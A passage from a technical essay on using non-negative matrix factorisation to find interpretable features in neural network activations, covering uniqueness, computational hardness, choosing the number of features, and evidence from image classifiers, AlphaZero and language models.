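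Σ (2 − z_j)(2 − d_j) = 12 − 2·3 − 2·3 + Σ z_j·d_j = Σ z_j·d_j

so the reconstruction is the same, but the features are different.

### Pure examples are not enough

Donoho and Stodden's theorem guarantees a unique factorisation only when separability and the other conditions hold, and their separability concerns pixels that belong to only one pattern. *Understanding AI from the Inside* instead describes separability as each feature appearing in at least one sufficiently pure example, and cites Donoho and Stodden for the claim that NMF is then unique, which their theorem does not show.

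Pure examples alone don't make the dictionary unique. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the inputs are (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 3). The features (1, 2) and (2, 1) each have a pure example, and the third input is their sum. Yet (1, 0) and (0, 1) also reconstruct all three inputs exactly. Pure examples keep the cone spanned by the features from shrinking, but the features also need zeros in the right places to keep it from widening.

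One can also choose among the possible dictionaries by adding a preference. Minimum-volume NMF favours features that span a small volume, which in this example are (1, 2) and (2, 1). That may be sensible, but it is an assumption about the features that the activations don't establish.

### Do activations meet the conditions?

ReLU layers produce many zeros, which helps make the factorisation unique. A single grid position is also more likely to be nearly pure than a whole photograph, since a small patch may contain only grass. Averaging over the grid leaves fewer zeros and fewer nearly pure samples. With a 14 × 14 grid, a neuron's average is zero only if the neuron is inactive at all 196 positions.

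Adding inputs makes the codes more likely to qualify, because a factor with more rows is more likely to be separable or sufficiently scattered if its rows come from a suitable continuous distribution (*Recovering Joint Probability of Discrete Random Variables from Pairwise Marginals*, 2020). The round cone also shrinks quickly as k grows, so many datasets should satisfy the condition, according to *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (2018). However, more photographs won't help if two concepts always occur together.

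The uniqueness conditions are harder to meet for the dictionary, because it has only d columns and a researcher can't add neurons to a trained layer. According to *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022), both factors are unlikely to meet them in practice, since usually only one is sparse. Anchor neurons seem especially implausible. If every feature had one, we could read the feature's coefficient directly from that neuron, but we use NMF because features share neurons.

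The theorems also assume an exact factorisation, but factorisations of real activations are far from exact. Fel and colleagues report relative errors of 0.57 to 0.75 for NMF on the penultimate layers of three image networks. I would therefore test uniqueness on each layer by comparing runs, and use the theorems as a guide to what might go wrong.

### Why the best dictionary is hard to find

Real ambiguity can also take the form of isolated solutions with nothing in between. Vavasis (2007), in *On the complexity of nonnegative matrix factorization*, gives an example with four points in a square, and exactly two triangles that contain the points and fit inside the square. Written as activations of four neurons, it looks like this:

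| Activations | Code with (0, 1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1, 0), (2, 0, 1, 1) | Code with (1, 0, 0, 1), (1, 0, 1, 0), (0, 2, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 4, 2, 2) | (2, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 2) |
| (4, 0, 2, 2) | (0, 0, 2) | (2, 2, 0) |
| (2, 2, 1, 3) | (2, 0, 1) | (2, 0, 1) |
| (2, 2, 3, 1) | (0, 2, 1) | (0, 2, 1) |

Apart from changes to the order or scale of the features, no other three-feature dictionary gives an exact factorisation. Searching for nested pairs would not reveal this ambiguity, because neither factorisation contains a nested pair.

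Vavasis uses the two solutions to represent the "true" and "false" of a logical variable. For any 3-SAT problem, which asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each, he builds a matrix that has an exact factorisation if and only if such an assignment exists. A fast algorithm for exact NMF would therefore also solve 3-SAT, which is NP-hard, so exact NMF is NP-hard too, even when k equals the rank of A. *A universality theorem for nonnegative matrix factorizations* (2016) shows that the set of all exact factorisations of a matrix can be arbitrarily complicated.

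*Computing a Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2011) gives an algorithm for exact NMF whose running time is polynomial in n and d for any fixed k, though the exponent grows rapidly with k. Approximation is harder: *Strong NP-Hardness of Rank-2 Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Vandaele, 2026) proves that finding the dictionary with the lowest squared error is NP-hard even for k = 2. The proof converts a graph into a matrix whose lowest factorisation error determines the size of the graph's largest clique, a set of vertices in which every two are connected. The SVD still solves k = 1, and it also leads to the optimum for k = 2 whenever its best two-term reconstruction has no negative entries.

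These results mean that a low error from several restarts doesn't prove that the dictionary is the best one. They describe the worst case, though, so real activations may be easier to factorise.

Pure inputs make the exact problem tractable because the features are then among the rows of A, up to scale. An algorithm can find them by removing all-zero rows, keeping one row from each group of multiples, and testing each remaining row with NNLS, using the other rows as a dictionary. Rows with zero error are mixtures, and the rest are the features. Among (2, 2, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (2, 3, 1), only the last is a non-negative combination of the others, so the first two are the features. This requires solving at most n convex problems instead of searching through every set of k rows.

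Arora and colleagues use the other version of separability, in which every feature has an anchor neuron, but swapping the rows and columns of A turns one version into the other. Their algorithm also tolerates some noise, though *Sparse Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2020) specifies that the noise must be sufficiently small. This is a serious limitation here because, in a layer with hundreds of neurons, almost every row will differ slightly from any combination of the others, so a practical method needs a threshold for how large a difference counts.

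An efficient algorithm doesn't make the dictionary unique either. Given the data rows (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 3), the algorithm returns the first two as the dictionary, although (1, 0) and (0, 1) fit the data equally well.

### How many features can the dictionary hold?

Once k reaches d, one feature per neuron gives the perfect but trivial reconstruction mentioned earlier:

A = A·I

When the number of features k equals the number of neurons d, the dictionary can be the identity matrix and the codes can be the activations themselves, so we learn nothing about which neurons are active together. Any features beyond d can be arbitrary, since the codes needn't use them. Similarly, once k reaches the number of inputs n, every input can be its own feature.

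Even when k is smaller than d, a dictionary can reach a low error without finding patterns shared across neurons. A dictionary of k single neurons reconstructs those neurons perfectly and misses the rest, so its relative squared error is the missing neurons' share of the total squared activity. If the 400 most active neurons of a 512-neuron layer account for 95% of that activity, then 400 single-neuron features already reach an error of 5%. This baseline takes seconds to compute, and an NMF dictionary that barely beats it has found few shared patterns, even if its error is low.

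An overcomplete dictionary needs a sparsity constraint on the codes. If each input activates 100 neurons but its code is limited to ten non-zero coefficients, the identity dictionary, which has one feature per neuron, can reconstruct only ten of those neurons. Features that combine neurons then become useful.

Researchers can also get around the limit by fitting one dictionary per class. With 25 features for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the combined dictionary has 25,000 features, compared with 2,048 neurons in the last hidden layer of ResNet50. Fel and colleagues point out that such combined dictionaries are typically overcomplete. Each image uses only its own class's features, which acts as a sparsity constraint. However, a concept such as grass may appear in dozens of the class dictionaries, as a slightly different feature each time.

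### Superposition and features that lower activity

The size limit matters because a layer may contain more features than neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* says that, under the superposition hypothesis, networks encode far more features than a layer has dimensions by using nearly perpendicular directions. This is a stronger claim than saying that neurons are ambiguous, meaning that they take part in several concepts. The survey cites work by Lecomte and colleagues in which neurons became ambiguous even though there were enough of them for every feature. Ambiguous neurons alone therefore do not prove that a layer needs an overcomplete dictionary.

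Non-negative features can be nearly perpendicular only if they put little weight on the same neurons, since no negative products can cancel the positive ones. Two features with random entries between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity (their dot product after scaling both to length 1) of about 0.75. If each feature instead uses only ten random neurons out of 512, with equal weights, the average similarity is 0.02. A non-negative dictionary could therefore hold many more features than neurons with little interference, but only if the features themselves are sparse.

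A non-negative dictionary can't contain a feature that lowers a neuron's activation. For example, if two neurons normally have the activations (0, 2) and a concept changes them to (1, 1), the concept's effect is (1, −1). NMF could represent the two situations with the features (0, 2) and (1, 1), but then the absence of the concept would have its own feature. With several such concepts, NMF could need a separate feature for many of their combinations. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* avoids this problem by using semi-NMF, which allows features to have negative entries.

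### Choosing the number of features

If k is too small, NMF merges patterns. On the earlier rows (2, 2, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (2, 3, 1), the best single feature is proportional to (1, 1.37, 0.37), a blend of (1, 1, 0) with some of (0, 1, 1). If k is too large, features may split, duplicate each other or shrink towards single neurons. With k = 3, several dictionaries reconstruct the same rows exactly, including the identity matrix and the three rows themselves. A feature for dogs' heads might split into one for ears and one for snouts, and whether that is better depends on what the researcher wants to know.

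PCA's error is an unreliable guide to k, because PCA can combine positive and negative values to reconstruct the same data with fewer features. In the Swimmer dataset, each of the four limbs has a starting position and three others, so every image is the starting image plus some combination of 12 possible changes. PCA therefore needs only 13 features, although there are 16 limb patterns.

Error on held-out inputs usually keeps falling as k grows, and the identity dictionary brings it to zero, so k can't be chosen simply by minimising this error. One can look for the k where the improvement slows down, but the curve often has no clear bend.

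A harder test hides some neurons of each test input, computes the code from the visible neurons, and uses that code to predict the hidden ones. With the dictionary (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), hiding neuron 2 of (2, 3, 1) still gives the code (2, 1), which correctly predicts 3. With the identity dictionary, the visible neurons give no information about the hidden one, so the natural prediction is zero. The test therefore favours dictionaries whose patterns connect neurons. It can still miss rare features, because they hardly affect the average error, and a dictionary can predict well without being easy to interpret.

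**Agreement across restarts.** Fit the same k several times from different random starts. For each pair of runs:

1. Scale every feature to length 1.
2. Compute the cosine similarity of each feature in the first run with each feature in the second.
3. Match the features one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible. The Hungarian algorithm does this efficiently.
4. Report the average similarity of the matched pairs, along with the individual values.

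Matching the most similar pair first can miss the matching with the highest average similarity. Suppose feature 1 has similarities of 0.90 and 0.80 with the two features of the other run, and feature 2 has similarities of 0.85 and 0.10. Taking the 0.90 first leaves feature 2 with 0.10, for an average of 0.50. The Hungarian algorithm gives 0.80 and 0.85, for an average of 0.825.

Fel and colleagues use the same matching to compare dictionaries learned from different 1,000-image subsets of the data, and find NMF much more stable than PCA. Using different subsets also tests whether the features depend on particular images, whereas restarting on the same data isolates the effects of the algorithm and of ambiguity. *Nonnegative matrix factorization and the principle of the common cause* (2025) reports that NMF's features are stable against both noise in the data and changes in the random seed.

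High agreement between runs can be misleading. Bhusal and colleagues use the NNDSVD starting point, which is the same every time, so repeated runs agree even if many other dictionaries fit equally well. Random starts can also share a bias towards one solution. Unrelated dense features have a similarity of about 0.75, so a score of 0.8 may be only weak evidence that two features match. Shuffling the entries within each feature and repeating the matching gives a baseline.

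The most stable k is not necessarily the best one. The best single feature is almost always unique, so k = 1 should score nearly perfectly even though it merges everything. A better choice is the largest k at which most features still recur across runs. Low agreement may only mean that the runs haven't converged, but if they have converged to the same error with different features, that is direct evidence that the factorisation is ambiguous.

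To inspect a feature, a person looks at the inputs with the largest coefficients and a few with moderate ones. The moderate ones matter because a feature that seems to represent dogs' heads, judging by its largest coefficients, may also respond more weakly to many kinds of fur. Inspection can detect merged and duplicated features that the reconstruction error doesn't reveal, but it can't show which features the dictionary lacks. People can also find a theme in almost any set of images. Mixing in sets of randomly chosen images, without telling the person which sets are random, shows how often they find a theme where there is none.

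The numerical tests take less effort than inspecting the features, so it makes sense to use them first to narrow k to two or three values. If a feature recurs at all of these values, its interpretation depends less on the choice of k.

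## What has the method found in image and game-playing networks?

We may learn little about a network from a dictionary, even one that is stable and has a low reconstruction error. Researchers have therefore tested whether the features match objects that people recognise, whether people can use them to predict the network's behaviour, and whether changing a coefficient changes the output. Success on one of these tests doesn't guarantee success on another.

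Most of the evidence comes from five papers. The first four in the table study image classifiers. The fifth, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), studies a network that learned chess by playing against itself.

| Study | Network and layer | Inputs | Features (k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collins and colleagues | mainly VGG-19, last convolutional layer | sets of 5 to 2,008 photographs with a common subject | mostly 1 to 4 |
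| Zhang and colleagues (ICE) | ResNet50 and Inception-V3, last feature map | one class at a time, from ImageNet and a dataset of birds | 5 to 50 |
| *CRAFT* | ResNet50V2, starting near the output | crops of images that the network assigns to one class | 25 |
| Fel and colleagues | EfficientNetV2, ResNet50 and MobileNetV2, penultimate layer | ten ImageNet classes, 16,000 images each | probably 20 |
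| McGrath and colleagues | AlphaZero, all 20 blocks | 10,000 chess positions | 36 per block |

### Heat maps that land on objects

Collins and colleagues called their method Deep Feature Factorization. They began with five sets of photographs from iCoseg, a collection where each set shows the same subject on the same occasion. They recorded the last convolutional layer of VGG-19, increased k step by step, and turned each feature's coefficients into heat maps.

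When the method was run on photographs of a gymnast with only one feature, that feature covered most of her body. With two features, it separated her midsection from her limbs. With three, it separated her arms from her legs, and with four, the fourth feature covered the beam. The method also split photographs of pyramids and of the Taj Mahal into sensible parts, although the network was not trained to recognise either as a class. One of the sets of photographs contained only five images.

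To score the heat maps, Collins and colleagues kept the highest quarter of each feature's values and compared the result with hand-drawn outlines. The score is the area the two share divided by the area they cover together. With k = 1, NMF scored 65% on the elephant set, while three methods designed for outlining shared objects scored between 43% and 75%. On the gymnast set, NMF scored 43%, against 94% for the only rival with a result. NMF averaged 51% over all five sets, compared with 66% for the one rival tested on all of them. A clean-up step that fits the heat maps more closely to the photographs raised NMF's average to 62%.

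The scoring rule underrates small parts. If a mask covers 25% of the pixels and a part covers 2%, the score can't exceed 2/25, or 8%. This may partly explain why the elephants' legs scored only 16% with k = 4. But the naming rule is lenient, because each feature gets the name of every part that it more than half covers, and its score is based on all of those parts combined. One elephant feature scored 58% as "torso/back/head", which is a good match for most of an elephant but not for any one part.

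The best-known result comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, whose photographs are much more varied. Collins and colleagues used a single feature for each of 20 object classes and drew a box around the largest highlighted region. A box counted as correct if it overlapped an annotated box by more than 50%. The average success rate was 42.87%, or 43.51% after the clean-up step, compared with 41.97% for the best competing method listed.

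That lead is narrow, and the results differ widely between classes. Without the clean-up, the method did better than that rival on eight classes and worse on eleven. Its largest leads were on dogs (67% against 45%) and dining tables (32% against 12%), but it found only 4% of chairs.

The SVD solves NMF when k = 1, so PCA without centring would have given the same heat maps. The result is therefore also not evidence that the non-negativity constraint helps.

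Tests with several features are more relevant. On cows, with k = 3, the method scored 40.5% for heads and 21.6% for legs, while a system trained on outlines of the parts scored 41.6% and 31.0%. The gap was wider for horses' heads, where the method scored 28.9% and the trained system 47.2%. Collins and colleagues matched features to parts by looking at the heat maps of only five of roughly 140 images, so the method could save a lot of labelling.

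Some features were finer than the annotations. Two motorbike features covered the top and the bottom of the wheels, but the annotators had outlined only whole wheels. With k = 4, a feature for people appeared, since 60% of the motorbike photographs include a person.

None of these part-by-part tests includes PCA or k-means, so we can't tell whether NMF was necessary or whether any reasonable way of grouping VGG-19's activations would have found the same parts. The results also varied by network, with distinctly lower overlap on iCoseg for ResNet-101 than for the VGG networks.

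Olah and colleagues also applied NMF to an image network in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018). They used it to condense the activations for an interactive display, not to measure how well the features match objects.

### Comparisons with PCA and k-means

Fel and colleagues provide the direct comparison that the heat-map tests lack. They fitted all three methods to the same activations, one class at a time, and averaged the results over ten classes. These are the numbers for ResNet50:

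| Measure | PCA | k-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reconstruction error (lower is better) | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Share of zeros in the codes (higher is sparser) | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Instability across data subsets (lower is better) | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Distance between the distributions of real and reconstructed activations (lower is better) | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Distance from a reconstruction to the closest real activations (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

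The paper's sparsity values only make sense as the share of coefficients that are zero, although its text defines sparsity as the share that are not zero. A k-means code has exactly one non-zero coefficient out of k, so under the text's definition its sparsity would be 1/k, which cannot be the reported 0.95. As a share of zeros, 0.95 implies a k between 19 and 22, allowing for rounding, and 20 is the natural guess.

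NMF's error is close to PCA's. If the relative error is a ratio of lengths, as its name suggests, NMF leaves 32% of the squared activity unexplained and PCA leaves 29%. But NMF's features change much less than PCA's from one subset of images to the next. The other two networks show the same pattern, with instabilities of 0.17 and 0.16 for NMF and 0.41 and 0.43 for PCA.

Part of PCA's instability may come from directions with nearly equal variance. PCA can rotate these directions among themselves without losing much accuracy, so the space they span could be stable even when the individual features aren't. That stability would be of little help in naming the features one by one.

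NMF is strictly best in only one of fifteen comparisons (five measures on each of three networks) and ties for first in three. Fel and colleagues recommend it as a compromise, which seems fair. K-means is the better choice if only stability matters, and PCA is better if only reconstruction does.

Zhang and colleagues found the same ranking when they compared the network's outputs instead of its activations. They fitted a separate dictionary for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and for each of 200 bird species, with k from 5 to 50, and tested on held-out images. PCA preserved the outputs best and k-means worst. NMF was close to PCA when k was small and fell further behind as k grew.

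Using the reconstructions themselves as a classifier lowered accuracy by 2–5% for both PCA and NMF when there were at least 30 features. The label test allowed only five candidate classes for each image, so it was easier than choosing among all 1,000.

### Can people recognise the features?

Zhang and colleagues argue that researchers should measure interpretability in experiments with people instead of relying on intuition and selected examples. They recruited 157 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk and assigned each to one network and one method. In each trial, a participant saw a photograph with one region highlighted and had to choose which of five candidate features from the same class matched that region. Five example images illustrated each candidate. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

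| Network and data | NMF | k-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF beat PCA by 23 to 37 percentage points in three comparisons, all statistically significant (p < 0.001). Its lead over k-means was significant only for Inception-V3 (p = 0.019). Zhang and colleagues conclude that NMF's features are at least as interpretable as those from k-means.

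The claim "at least as interpretable" is somewhat stronger than the data support. On ResNet50 with ImageNet, NMF's lead of 8 points is about 0.7 standard deviations, and a test with groups of about 17 people will often fail to detect a difference of that size. The experiment therefore doesn't establish either that NMF is better there or that the two are equal.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. On ResNet50 with ImageNet, people who saw PCA features got only half as many answers right as people who saw NMF features, but the two groups were about equally confident (78.3% for PCA and 77.7% for NMF). Asking people whether an explanation makes sense would have missed this difference in accuracy.

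Participants also described each feature in one or two words. Zhang and colleagues measured how similar different people's descriptions were, using word vectors (lists of numbers that place words with related meanings close together). For the bird images, people's descriptions of NMF features agreed more than their descriptions of PCA features, with an average similarity of 0.70 against 0.59. On ImageNet, the difference was not significant for either network.

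The comparison may be a little unfair to PCA, because a PCA feature has a positive and a negative side and the display showed only the images with the highest scores. More importantly, matching a highlighted snout to other snouts shows that the feature is recognisable, but not that the participant could predict how the network classifies a new photograph.

### Can people predict the network?

The human experiments in *CRAFT* directly test whether people can predict the network's answers. The method first selects images by the network's answer instead of the correct label, so that the network's mistakes are included. In one example, ResNet50 classified an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. The two most influential features were dirt, which is common in photographs of shovels, and ski trousers, which people often wear to clear snow.

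CRAFT then cuts random crops from the images, enlarges them to the network's input size, and averages each crop's activations over the grid. An earlier method, ACE, used k-means instead of NMF. It cut images into irregular segments and filled in the surroundings with a fixed value, which can create misleading activations. Crops are a more natural input because modern image classifiers are often trained on them.

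The prediction test had three rounds. In each, participants studied five images with the network's predictions and explanations, then predicted its answers on seven new images without explanations. The utility score is their average accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who trained without explanations.

| Task | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with CRAFT | Utility of CRAFT | Utility of the best heat-map method | Utility of ACE |
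|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 61.6% | 94.5% | 1.53 | 1.34 | 1.15 |
| Leaves | 75.2% | 86.1% | 1.15 | 1.13 | 1.05 |
| Kit foxes and red foxes | 59.9% | 52.2% | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

When the task was to discover a bias in the classifier, participants given CRAFT's explanations predicted the classifier's answers almost perfectly. CRAFT also helped with the leaf images, where the network's visual strategy is too difficult for a non-expert to work out, but it beat the best heat-map method by only about one percentage point.

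CRAFT failed on the fox task, which was about understanding difficult errors. No method improved on the baseline, and people who saw CRAFT's explanations did worse than people who saw none. The CRAFT group's accuracy fell from 56.5% in the first round to 49.4% in the last, about the same as guessing between two answers.

The experiment doesn't isolate NMF's contribution, because CRAFT also differs from ACE in its crops, its measure of importance and its heat maps. A version of CRAFT without the heat maps scored 1.38, 1.12 and 0.88, so the heat maps helped most with the huskies and wolves. This version still beat ACE on all three tasks, but replacing NMF with k-means inside CRAFT would have been a cleaner test of NMF.

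The appendix to *CRAFT* reports between 22 and 32 participants per group. The appendix gives a total of 84 for the huskies and wolves, but the three groups add up to 76. It lists groups only for CRAFT, CRAFT without heat maps and ACE, so the scores of the other heat-map methods probably come from the earlier study that created the benchmark, with different participants.

### Splitting a feature into smaller ones

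A late layer of a classifier tends to give all images of one class similar activations, which can merge several concepts into a single feature. When a feature is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops with the largest coefficients for it, records their activations at an earlier layer, and runs NMF again. The new features split the old one into parts, and repeating this gives a hierarchy of features for each class.

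The researchers tested these splits on 36 machine-learning experts and 37 other people. In the first task, participants saw five crops from the same class, four of which shared a feature, and had to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

Experts found the odd one out in 70.2% of trials with the original features and 74.8% with the smaller ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). Non-experts' accuracy rose from 61.1% to 67.0% (p = 0.043). Both groups did far better than guessing even with the original features. All five crops came from the same class, so participants couldn't succeed by recognising the class alone.

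In the second task, participants saw a crop and chose whether it fitted better with the images of the original feature or with those of the smaller one. About 75% of choices in both groups favoured the smaller feature. This is weaker evidence, because a narrower set of images will usually look more like one of its members. Grouping the crops by colour might have produced a similar preference. A fairer test would have compared NMF's split with a split of the same size made by another method.

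### Does the network use the features?

To measure a feature's effect on the output, *CRAFT* multiplies every coefficient in a code by its own random number between 0 and 1. It reconstructs the activations from the result and runs them through the rest of the network. If z is the code, m is the row of random multipliers and h is the rest of the network, then the output is

y = h((z_1·m_1, …, z_k·m_k)D)

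The importance of feature j is the variance that remains, on average, when all the other multipliers are fixed, divided by the total variance:

S_j = E[Var(y | every multiplier except m_j)] / Var(y)

This is the total Sobol index, which comes from sensitivity analysis. If y = 3m₁ + m₂, the first feature has an index of 0.9 and the second has 0.1. If y = m₁·m₂, both have an index of 4/7, or about 0.57. These indices add up to more than 1 because each includes the interaction between the features.

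The index used in CRAFT measures how strongly a feature affects the class score, but not whether the feature raises or lowers it. If y = −3m₁ + m₂, the values are still 0.9 and 0.1, although the first feature now lowers the score.

ICE instead uses TCAV, which measures the slope of the class score in the direction of a feature. The slope shows whether the feature raises or lowers the score, but only for a very small change, and it can be noisy in layers far from the output.

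The calculation becomes exact if the rest of the network only averages the activations over the grid and applies a linear classifier. Let w be the weights for one class and z̄_j the average coefficient of feature j. The feature then contributes

z̄_j · (d_j·w)

to the class score, where d_j·w is the dot product of the feature with the weights. With the features (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) and the weights w = (2, −1, 1), the dot products are 1 and 0. The activations (2, 3, 1) have the code (2, 1), so the first feature contributes 2 and the second contributes nothing. The second feature is necessary for reconstructing the activations and irrelevant to this class, like the grass in the photographs of St Bernards. With real activations, the part that the reconstruction misses also contributes to the score, so Zhang and colleagues include it as a separate term.

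Fel and colleagues prove that four importance measures give the best possible order for removing features from this layer. One of them is occlusion, which sets a coefficient to zero and records the change in the score. All four order the features by their contribution to the class score. The Sobol index isn't one of the four, and it can put features in the wrong order because it has no sign. It would rank a feature that contributes −3 above one that contributes 2, so removing the top-ranked feature first would raise the score.

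No such formula exists for deeper parts of the network, so researchers remove features and measure how the output changes. The tests in *CRAFT* used 100,000 ImageNet images and five random seeds. Removing features in order of their Sobol indices lowered the class score faster than removing them in TCAV order, and adding them back in Sobol order raised it faster. The same was true for features found by PCA or independent component analysis.

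These tests are the best evidence in this group of studies that the features affect outputs, because they change the coefficients and measure the effect. But they mainly compare two ways of ranking features. Sobol indices were the better ranking with PCA too, so the result doesn't favour NMF. Removing several features can create combinations of activations that no image would produce, and the network's response to them may be weak evidence of how it handles real photographs.

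A feature's importance can also help explain individual mistakes. For each image that ResNet50 classified as a lemon, Fel and colleagues found the feature with the largest effect on the score. In 90% of images, it was the texture of the peel. When the top feature was a pile of round yellow objects, the network was right only 40% of the time. It mistook an orange for a lemon because of its peel, and part of a cathedral roof because of its wedge shape. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers named the features after looking at the images. Smoothing the orange's peel and classifying the photograph again would test the explanation for that mistake.

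### Non-negative rank and memorisation

In *Detecting Memorization in ReLU Networks* (2018), Collins also replaced activations with their reconstructions to study memorisation. The method relies on non-negative rank, the smallest k for which a matrix has an exact NMF. The three-neuron example has a non-negative rank of 2 because two features are the fewest that can reproduce all three rows.

The test replaces the activations of one or more layers on a batch of similar inputs with an NMF reconstruction, and records how the network's predictions change as the number of features, k, varies. If a few features are enough to preserve the predictions, the layer handles the whole batch in much the same way. A network that has memorised its training examples individually should need more features, because its activations for different examples share less structure.

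Tiny activations have little influence on an NMF factorisation, since leaving them out hardly affects the squared error. A simpler approach that only compared which neurons are active for which inputs would count an activation of 0.001 as much as one of 10.

A high k may reflect memorisation, but it could also mean that the images in the batch are unusually varied or that the fitting algorithm stopped at a poor solution. Comparisons between networks should therefore use the same inputs and preferably several random starts.

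### Chess ideas in AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a useful test because it learned from games against itself, without human labels, so any chess ideas in its activations weren't copied from human games. An image classifier, by contrast, might have a feature for dogs' heads partly because people taught it to recognise dogs. Hilton and colleagues had already used NMF in reinforcement learning in 2020, on simpler systems.

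Each of AlphaZero's 20 blocks outputs 256 activations for every square of the board, which are never negative because the block ends with a ReLU. McGrath and colleagues recorded the activations for 10,000 random positions, which gives 640,000 rows for each block. They fitted 36 features per block, 720 in total, and drew each feature's coefficients over the board as a heat map.

Several features matched ideas that a chess player would recognise:

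- Some followed the diagonal moves available to the player, and others followed those available to the opponent. In the first block they covered only moves of up to three squares towards the upper right.
- A feature in the third block appeared to count how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square, which would help in working out exchanges.
- Another feature appeared to mark the player's possible moves, with larger coefficients for better ones. In one position it highlighted the capture of an undefended queen.

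The short diagonals fit the network's structure. Each convolution combines information only from neighbouring squares, so the network needs several blocks to connect distant squares on a bishop's diagonal.

Most features in the later blocks remain unexplained. McGrath and colleagues suggest that 36 may be the wrong number of features, or that some features are too complex to understand without tracing them back to earlier blocks. The heat maps also rely on the assumption that the activations at a square describe that square and its surroundings. The network's structure encourages this but doesn't guarantee it, so a later block could store information about one part of the board in another.

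The evidence for the named features consists of recognisable heat maps. McGrath and colleagues displayed 50 random positions and report that their interpretations held in most of them. They didn't change any coefficients to see whether AlphaZero would choose a different move, and they say an interpretation isn't definitive until someone has tested it quantitatively. A chess program could easily check the counting feature by counting the opponent's possible moves to each square and comparing the totals with the coefficients. The obvious test of the feature that seems to rate moves is to set it to zero and see whether the move probabilities change.

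### Do single classes and chosen examples flatter the method?

The image studies mostly fit a separate dictionary to each class or subject, which makes the task easier. A dictionary for one breed of dog only has to separate heads, legs and backgrounds, whereas one for all of ImageNet would also have to represent trucks, churches and musical instruments. Papers also tend to display their most convincing features.

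The studies include some controls against this. Zhang and colleagues drew 20 classes at random for each dataset, used the same classes for every method, and chose the target feature at random from the five most important. But they took each test photograph from the 10% of images that activated the target feature most strongly, so participants never saw moderate activations, which are harder to interpret. Collins and colleagues report results for all 20 PASCAL VOC classes and, for each of six classes, show a failure alongside the successful heat maps.

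The appendix to *CRAFT* repeats the procedure on a network with random weights to check that the features depend on what a network has learned. The random network's features for chainsaws mostly reflected colours, whereas the trained network's features included the engine, the blade and the tree trunk. NMF therefore doesn't find chainsaw parts in every network. The test is easy to pass, though, and the paper illustrates it with the three most relevant features of a single class.

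The appendix also uses optimisation to create artificial images that match a feature as closely as possible. These images resemble the crops with the largest coefficients. This helps because the artificial images don't come from the photographs the researchers used to name the feature, although a person still has to judge the resemblance.

The factorisation of AlphaZero used a random sample of 10,000 positions, whereas the others were fitted to one class at a time. The researchers also left more features unexplained in AlphaZero than in any other network. The networks and data differ too much to attribute this to the broader sample, but it is a reason to be cautious about extending the results for single classes to a whole network.

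More recent work has mostly built on these methods. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) presents CRAFT again with the same three additions to plain NMF: recursive splitting, an importance measure and heat maps for individual features. It also keeps the assumption that activations are non-negative. FACE, from the same year, is more informative because it tests CRAFT's reconstructions on another network. The drop in accuracy on photographs of trains, described earlier, shows that a CRAFT dictionary can lose information the classifier needs.

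## What can be done when activations take negative values?

AlphaZero's blocks end with a ReLU, so plain NMF could factorise their activations directly. Most language models use other activation functions, and many of their activations are negative. A product of two non-negative matrices can't contain a negative entry, so researchers have to change either the activations or the constraints.

### Where the negative values come from

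A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps a row of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. Each layer adds its results to that row, which can raise or lower any of the numbers, so they can be positive or negative.

Within each layer, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) computes a longer row of neuron activations from the residual stream. Each neuron then writes its own fixed vector back to the stream, multiplied by its activation. GPT-2's MLP neurons use the function GELU:

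GELU(x) = x · (probability that a standard normal variable is below x)

GELU resembles a ReLU, since it turns 3 into 2.996 and −3 into −0.004. But its output is negative for negative inputs, with a minimum of about −0.17 near x = −0.75.

Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 have gated MLPs, where each activation is the product of two numbers. The first comes from a function similar to GELU, and the second is a weighted sum that can have any value. If the first is 2 and the second is −3, the activation is −6. Negative activations can therefore be as large in magnitude as positive ones.

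### Changing the data

A small change to the three-neuron example shows the difficulty. The first pattern is still d₁ = (1, 1, 0), but the second now lowers neuron 2 instead of raising it, so d₂ = (0, −1, 1). The last two columns show two ways of making the activations non-negative.

| Activations | Made from | Clipped | Split into (positive, negative) parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 0) | 2·d₁ | (2, 2, 0) | (2, 0), (2, 0), (0, 0) |
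| (0, −1, 1) | d₂ | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) |
| (2, 1, 1) | 2·d₁ + d₂ | (2, 1, 1) | (2, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0) |

**Clipping** replaces every negative activation with zero. Ecco, a library for inspecting language models, does this in its *NMF* routine, with a code comment that GPT-2's GELU allows small negative values. The routine then runs scikit-learn's standard NMF, with ten features by default. It fixes the random seed, so repeated runs on the same text agree even if the dictionary is not unique.

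Clipping negative activations to zero changes each GELU activation by at most 0.17, but these changes can add up across the thousands of neurons in a layer. For example, if 3,000 neurons are at −0.1, their squared activations sum to 30, more than the 25 from a single neuron at 5. In a gated layer, clipping can remove about half of the activity.

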